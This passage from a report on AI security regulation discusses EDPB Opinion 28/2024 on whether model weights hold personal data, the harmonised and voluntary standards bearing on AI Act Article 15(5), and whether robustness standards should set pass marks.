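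If a thief copies only the letter-writing model's weights, the insurer's duties depend on whether those weights count as personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they contain fragments of language rather than records about people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December.

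The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so authorities have to judge each case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone, using any means reasonably likely to be used, could extract personal data about people in the training set or obtain it through queries. The opinion suggests testing models against attacks such as membership inference, model inversion and the regurgitation of training text.

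The insurer's leak tests could therefore serve as legal evidence. Fine-tuned models leaked many phone numbers in the e-mail experiment, so the insurer can't assume that its letter-writing model is anonymous. If the model isn't anonymous, the theft of its weights is a breach, and the insurer may have to warn thousands of customers. The insurer would have a stronger case for anonymity if it removed identifiers, fine-tuned with differential privacy and ran canary tests that found no memorised numbers.

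The opinion sets no maximum ε or extraction rate, so two authorities could judge the same test results differently. It guides authorities but does not bind the courts. It also expects an organisation that uses someone else's model to make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully, which is hard when only the developer has seen the training data.

### Which standards exist

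The AI Act relies on harmonised standards to turn words such as "appropriate" into technical instructions. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for most of this work, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was available, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. That standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system under Article 17. It creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15, so the model of a supplier that advertises compliance with EN 18286 may still be vulnerable to attack, even though the supplier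 has shown that it has quality management procedures.

The standard for Article 15(5), *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC opened it for comment in May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in Article 15(5). Its testing chapter covers resistance to poisoning and adversarial attacks, confidentiality, red-team exercises and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Organisations can also use the standard for systems that are not high-risk, so the insurer could borrow its structure for its own tests.

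The UK published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Under the first of its 13 principles, which concerns staff awareness, security training should cover AI threats, suit each person's role and change as new threats emerge. Developers should also learn secure techniques specific to AI. This is much more specific than Article 4, but no study has yet shown that such training helps staff catch an attack. Under the code, organisations should also consider data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference when they assess threats, and monitor systems in use.

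In December 2025, ETSI, a third European standards body, released EN 304 223, which builds on the UK's code. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, reported at the time that the UK would update its code to match and that a method for assessing conformity was in development. As of October 2026, the standard gave no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but a buyer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

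*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of voluntary guidance from the US agency NIST. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security goals, to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and in November NIST's page for the profile still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

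NIST is also writing control overlays for AI systems, which select and adapt measures from its general catalogue of security controls. It gave an update on them at a workshop in January 2026. The overlays could affect practice more than the profile, because US federal agencies already have to use the catalogue.

In 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC had a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, their guidance on security threats to AI systems. Because it is guidance, an organisation can't be certified against it. An organisation can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, but like EN 18286 that standard concerns the organisation's procedures. The NICE framework and the joint government guidance on data and supply chains are also voluntary for a private insurer.

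| Instrument | Status | Attacks it names | What it asks for | How an organisation shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | All three, with trojans as poisoning | Prevention, detection and response | Conformity assessment |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Law, applies now | None | Staff training or similar measures | Records of the measures taken |
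| GDPR and Opinion 28/2024 | Law, applies now; the opinion is advisory | Inversion, in the opinion | Prevention and breach notice | Records and test results |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | All three, with trojans as poisoning | Prevention, detection, response and testing | Documented measures and tests |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Mainly poisoning and inversion | Prevention, monitoring and training | Own declaration or a contract; assessment method in development when the standard came out |
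| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, voluntary | Attacks on AI systems in general | Prevention, detection and training | Self-assessment |
| NIST control overlays | In development in January 2026 | Depends on the final text | Selected security controls | Normal checks of those controls |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in 2025, guidance only | All three, with trojans as poisoning | Prevention and detection | No certificate |

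### Should a standard set a pass mark?

People who write and use these standards disagree about how exact they can be, and the draft prEN 18282 contains both positions. According to its scope, it is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But according to its introduction, techniques are not equally mature for all systems, and providers may use alternatives if they justify them in their documentation. Participants in NIST's January workshop similarly discussed the need for specific guidance and how stable the profile would be over time.

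The case for pass marks is that without them each supplier chooses its own test and decides what counts as passing. A company can choose a weak attack, report that its model resisted it and call the result appropriate. This concern has some support, since retests with AutoAttack showed that nearly all the defended models tested were less robust than their creators had stated. A fixed test would also let the insurer compare two suppliers and give an authority a firmer standard to enforce than a provider's opinion.

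The argument against requiring a minimum test score is that a model can pass the test and still fail in use. Suppose a standard required a photo classifier to label 60 per cent of attacked photos correctly when the attack changes no colour value by more than eight levels. A classifier could pass and still label every scratched car with a yellow sticker a write-off. Another might fail with 55 per cent, even though its owner inspects every car before paying and loses almost nothing to fraud. Attack methods also improve faster than standards bodies revise their standards.

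Suppliers can also game pass marks. A classifier with a true rate of 55 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching a pass mark of 60 per cent by luck on a test of 200 photos. A supplier that took ten such tests, each with new photos, would have about a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once. A standard with a pass mark therefore needs rules on the number of photos and attempts, and on who keeps the test set.

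For now, it seems better for standards to specify how defences are tested without setting a score they must reach. A standard could require an independent tester who knows how the defence works, and require the provider to publish the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and what the tester was allowed to see. Firm limits already make sense for ordinary controls, because compliance is easy to check. For example, a provider could be required to verify the hash of every training file before each run, or to restore an earlier model within a day.

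CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure under which an AI standard can skip its final formal vote if the comment stage goes well. The two bodies would then deal with the comments in the next version. If the European standard prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could come out with objections to its acceptance criteria unresolved, and providers might start designing their tests around it.
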